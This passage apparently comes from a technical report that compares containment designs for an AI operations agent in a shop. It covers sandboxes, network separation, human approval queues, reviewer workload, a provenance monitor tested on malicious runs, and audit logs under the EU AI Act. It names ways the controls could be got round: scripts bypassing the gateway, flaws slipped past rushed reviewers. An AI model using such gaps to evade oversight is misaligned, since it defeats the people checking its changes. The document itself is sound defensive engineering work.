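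| C. Virtual machine in production | Every production service that accepts its connections | About 25 seconds | 9.8 hours | $4.20, or up to $46 if machines wait for approval | A script connects to a service directly and avoids the gateway |
| D. Separate network | The data that the agent may read, and any harmful change that a reviewer approves | About 6 seconds | 9.7 hours | $4.20 | A reviewer misses a flaw, or the broker's rules allow too much |

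For the shop as described, D is the best choice. It has the smallest blast radius, and it takes no more staff time than C once the changes get a proper review. It is better than C because the network stops a script in the separate account from reaching the production database, even if the script finds a password.

Serious harm is still possible under D, because a person who has 10 minutes to check each change for hidden flaws may miss one.

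Design C would make more sense if the diagnostic scripts had to test connections between many production services, because running them from a separate network would require opening so many routes that the separation would offer little protection. With C, the database should accept changes only from the release pipeline, so that a script can't bypass approval. Design A suits a short trial against a test copy of the shop. Ten alerts a day would produce 180 prompts, which would take an hour to answer.

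### Ten times the alerts

With 2,000 alerts a day, A would need 200 hours of clicking and B would need 32, not counting time spent reviewing changes. D's 440 changes would take 77 hours to review, which is full-time work for almost ten people. Its sandboxes would cost only about $38 a day.

Ten approvers who share one queue would also be busy 96% of the time, but the average change would take about 32 minutes instead of 4.2 hours. Whoever finishes first takes the next change, so one slow review doesn't hold up everything behind it. A larger shop should therefore have its reviewers share one queue, except where a change needs a specialist.

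Few companies would assign ten people to this. Design D is still the best, but only if fixed rules decide the less risky changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are novel, irreversible or likely to have a large impact.

Suppose fixed rules and automatic tests can handle 280 of the 400 code changes, such as adjustments to a server setting that the pipeline can reverse immediately. People would then review 120 code changes and 40 database changes, which would take 30 hours. Five approvers would each be busy 75% of the time, and the average change would take about 15 minutes.

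The same framework calls for a maximum load per reviewer, set separately for each risk level. If the queue exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. To notice overload early, the shop could track the age of the oldest request, how long each review takes and how often reviewers catch deliberately planted errors. If requests pile up while review times fall, the reviewers are probably rushing.

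An automatic monitor might handle some of the remaining work. Hossain and colleagues tested one that records where data came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's restrictions or if the monitor can't tell whether it does. Out of 120 malicious runs, the number that caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, the agent also completed 4 fewer of 120 harmless tasks. When the monitor's records were incomplete, only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished. The tests covered office work and purchasing, so the shop would have to measure the effect on its own tasks.

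More alerts also mean larger bursts. At Amazon, requests for new sandboxes reached 132 in one second when two training runs started together, against an average of 1.8 per second over the whole campaign. A network fault at the shop could set off hundreds of alerts at once. Grouping alerts with the same likely cause before the agent starts would reduce the number of sandboxes needed and, more importantly, keep the agent from proposing the same repair many times.

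### A regulated database

If the production database holds medical or payment records, and a regulator expects human control and a complete record of changes, D is again the best design, with tighter limits on both reading and writing. The agent should see table structures and summary counts but no customer rows, because a leak would be a serious breach even if the agent changed no data.

The shop might also require two people to approve each database change. That adds an hour of review and raises the daily total to 8.7 hours, more than one person's working day. The added time is small because only four changes a day need a second approval.

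*SARC* shows how to turn a legal duty into a rule that software can check. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent has to wait for a person's decision before placing an order of €50,000 or more. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order.

The shop's agent may not count as high-risk, but the example is useful for testing its staffing. With one approver, 92% of changes would still be waiting for a reviewer after ten minutes, compared with about 1% with three. A strict ten-minute limit would therefore block nearly every change if the shop had only one approver.

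D also makes the record easier to check. *SARC* describes a program that checks an agent's log to confirm, for each action, which rules applied, whether the system checked them and how it responded. In D, the shop could do this with the records from its gateway, broker and pipeline. In C, the shop would also have to show that no script in the virtual machine had reached the database another way. *SARC* warns that a clean log doesn't prove legal compliance, because the rules may be based on a misinterpretation of the law.

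### A team of three

If the shop has only three engineers, the 9.7 hours for D would take 40% of their combined day. They would also have to build the gateway and the broker, and any of them might be on holiday when one fails. A reduced version of B becomes the best choice:

1. The agent runs on a separate server that holds only read-only credentials.
2. Commands run in a sandbox that fails closed, and the harness refuses exceptions instead of asking about them.
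3. The agent proposes changes as pull requests and can't apply them.
4. A fixed limit allows 15 code changes and 4 database changes a day.

The reviews then take 3.5 hours and the upkeep 1 hour, together 19% of the team's time. One engineer can handle the reviews, at an average of about 20 minutes per change. Once a day, the team can look through the refused commands and decide whether to add any to the allowlist.

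In this version, the agent proposes fewer repairs, and some investigations end early because a command needed an exception. The harness also shares a server with the scripts, so a flaw in the server's kernel could expose the read-only credentials. But the agent has no credentials that can change production, which removes the worst outcomes without needing a broker.

A hosted service could make D practical for such a team if the provider ran the harness, sandbox and gateway. AWS, for example, doesn't charge extra for its credential service when customers use it through the AWS gateway. The team would still have to write the rules, maintain the allowlist and review the changes, and reviewing is the largest part of the work in D.
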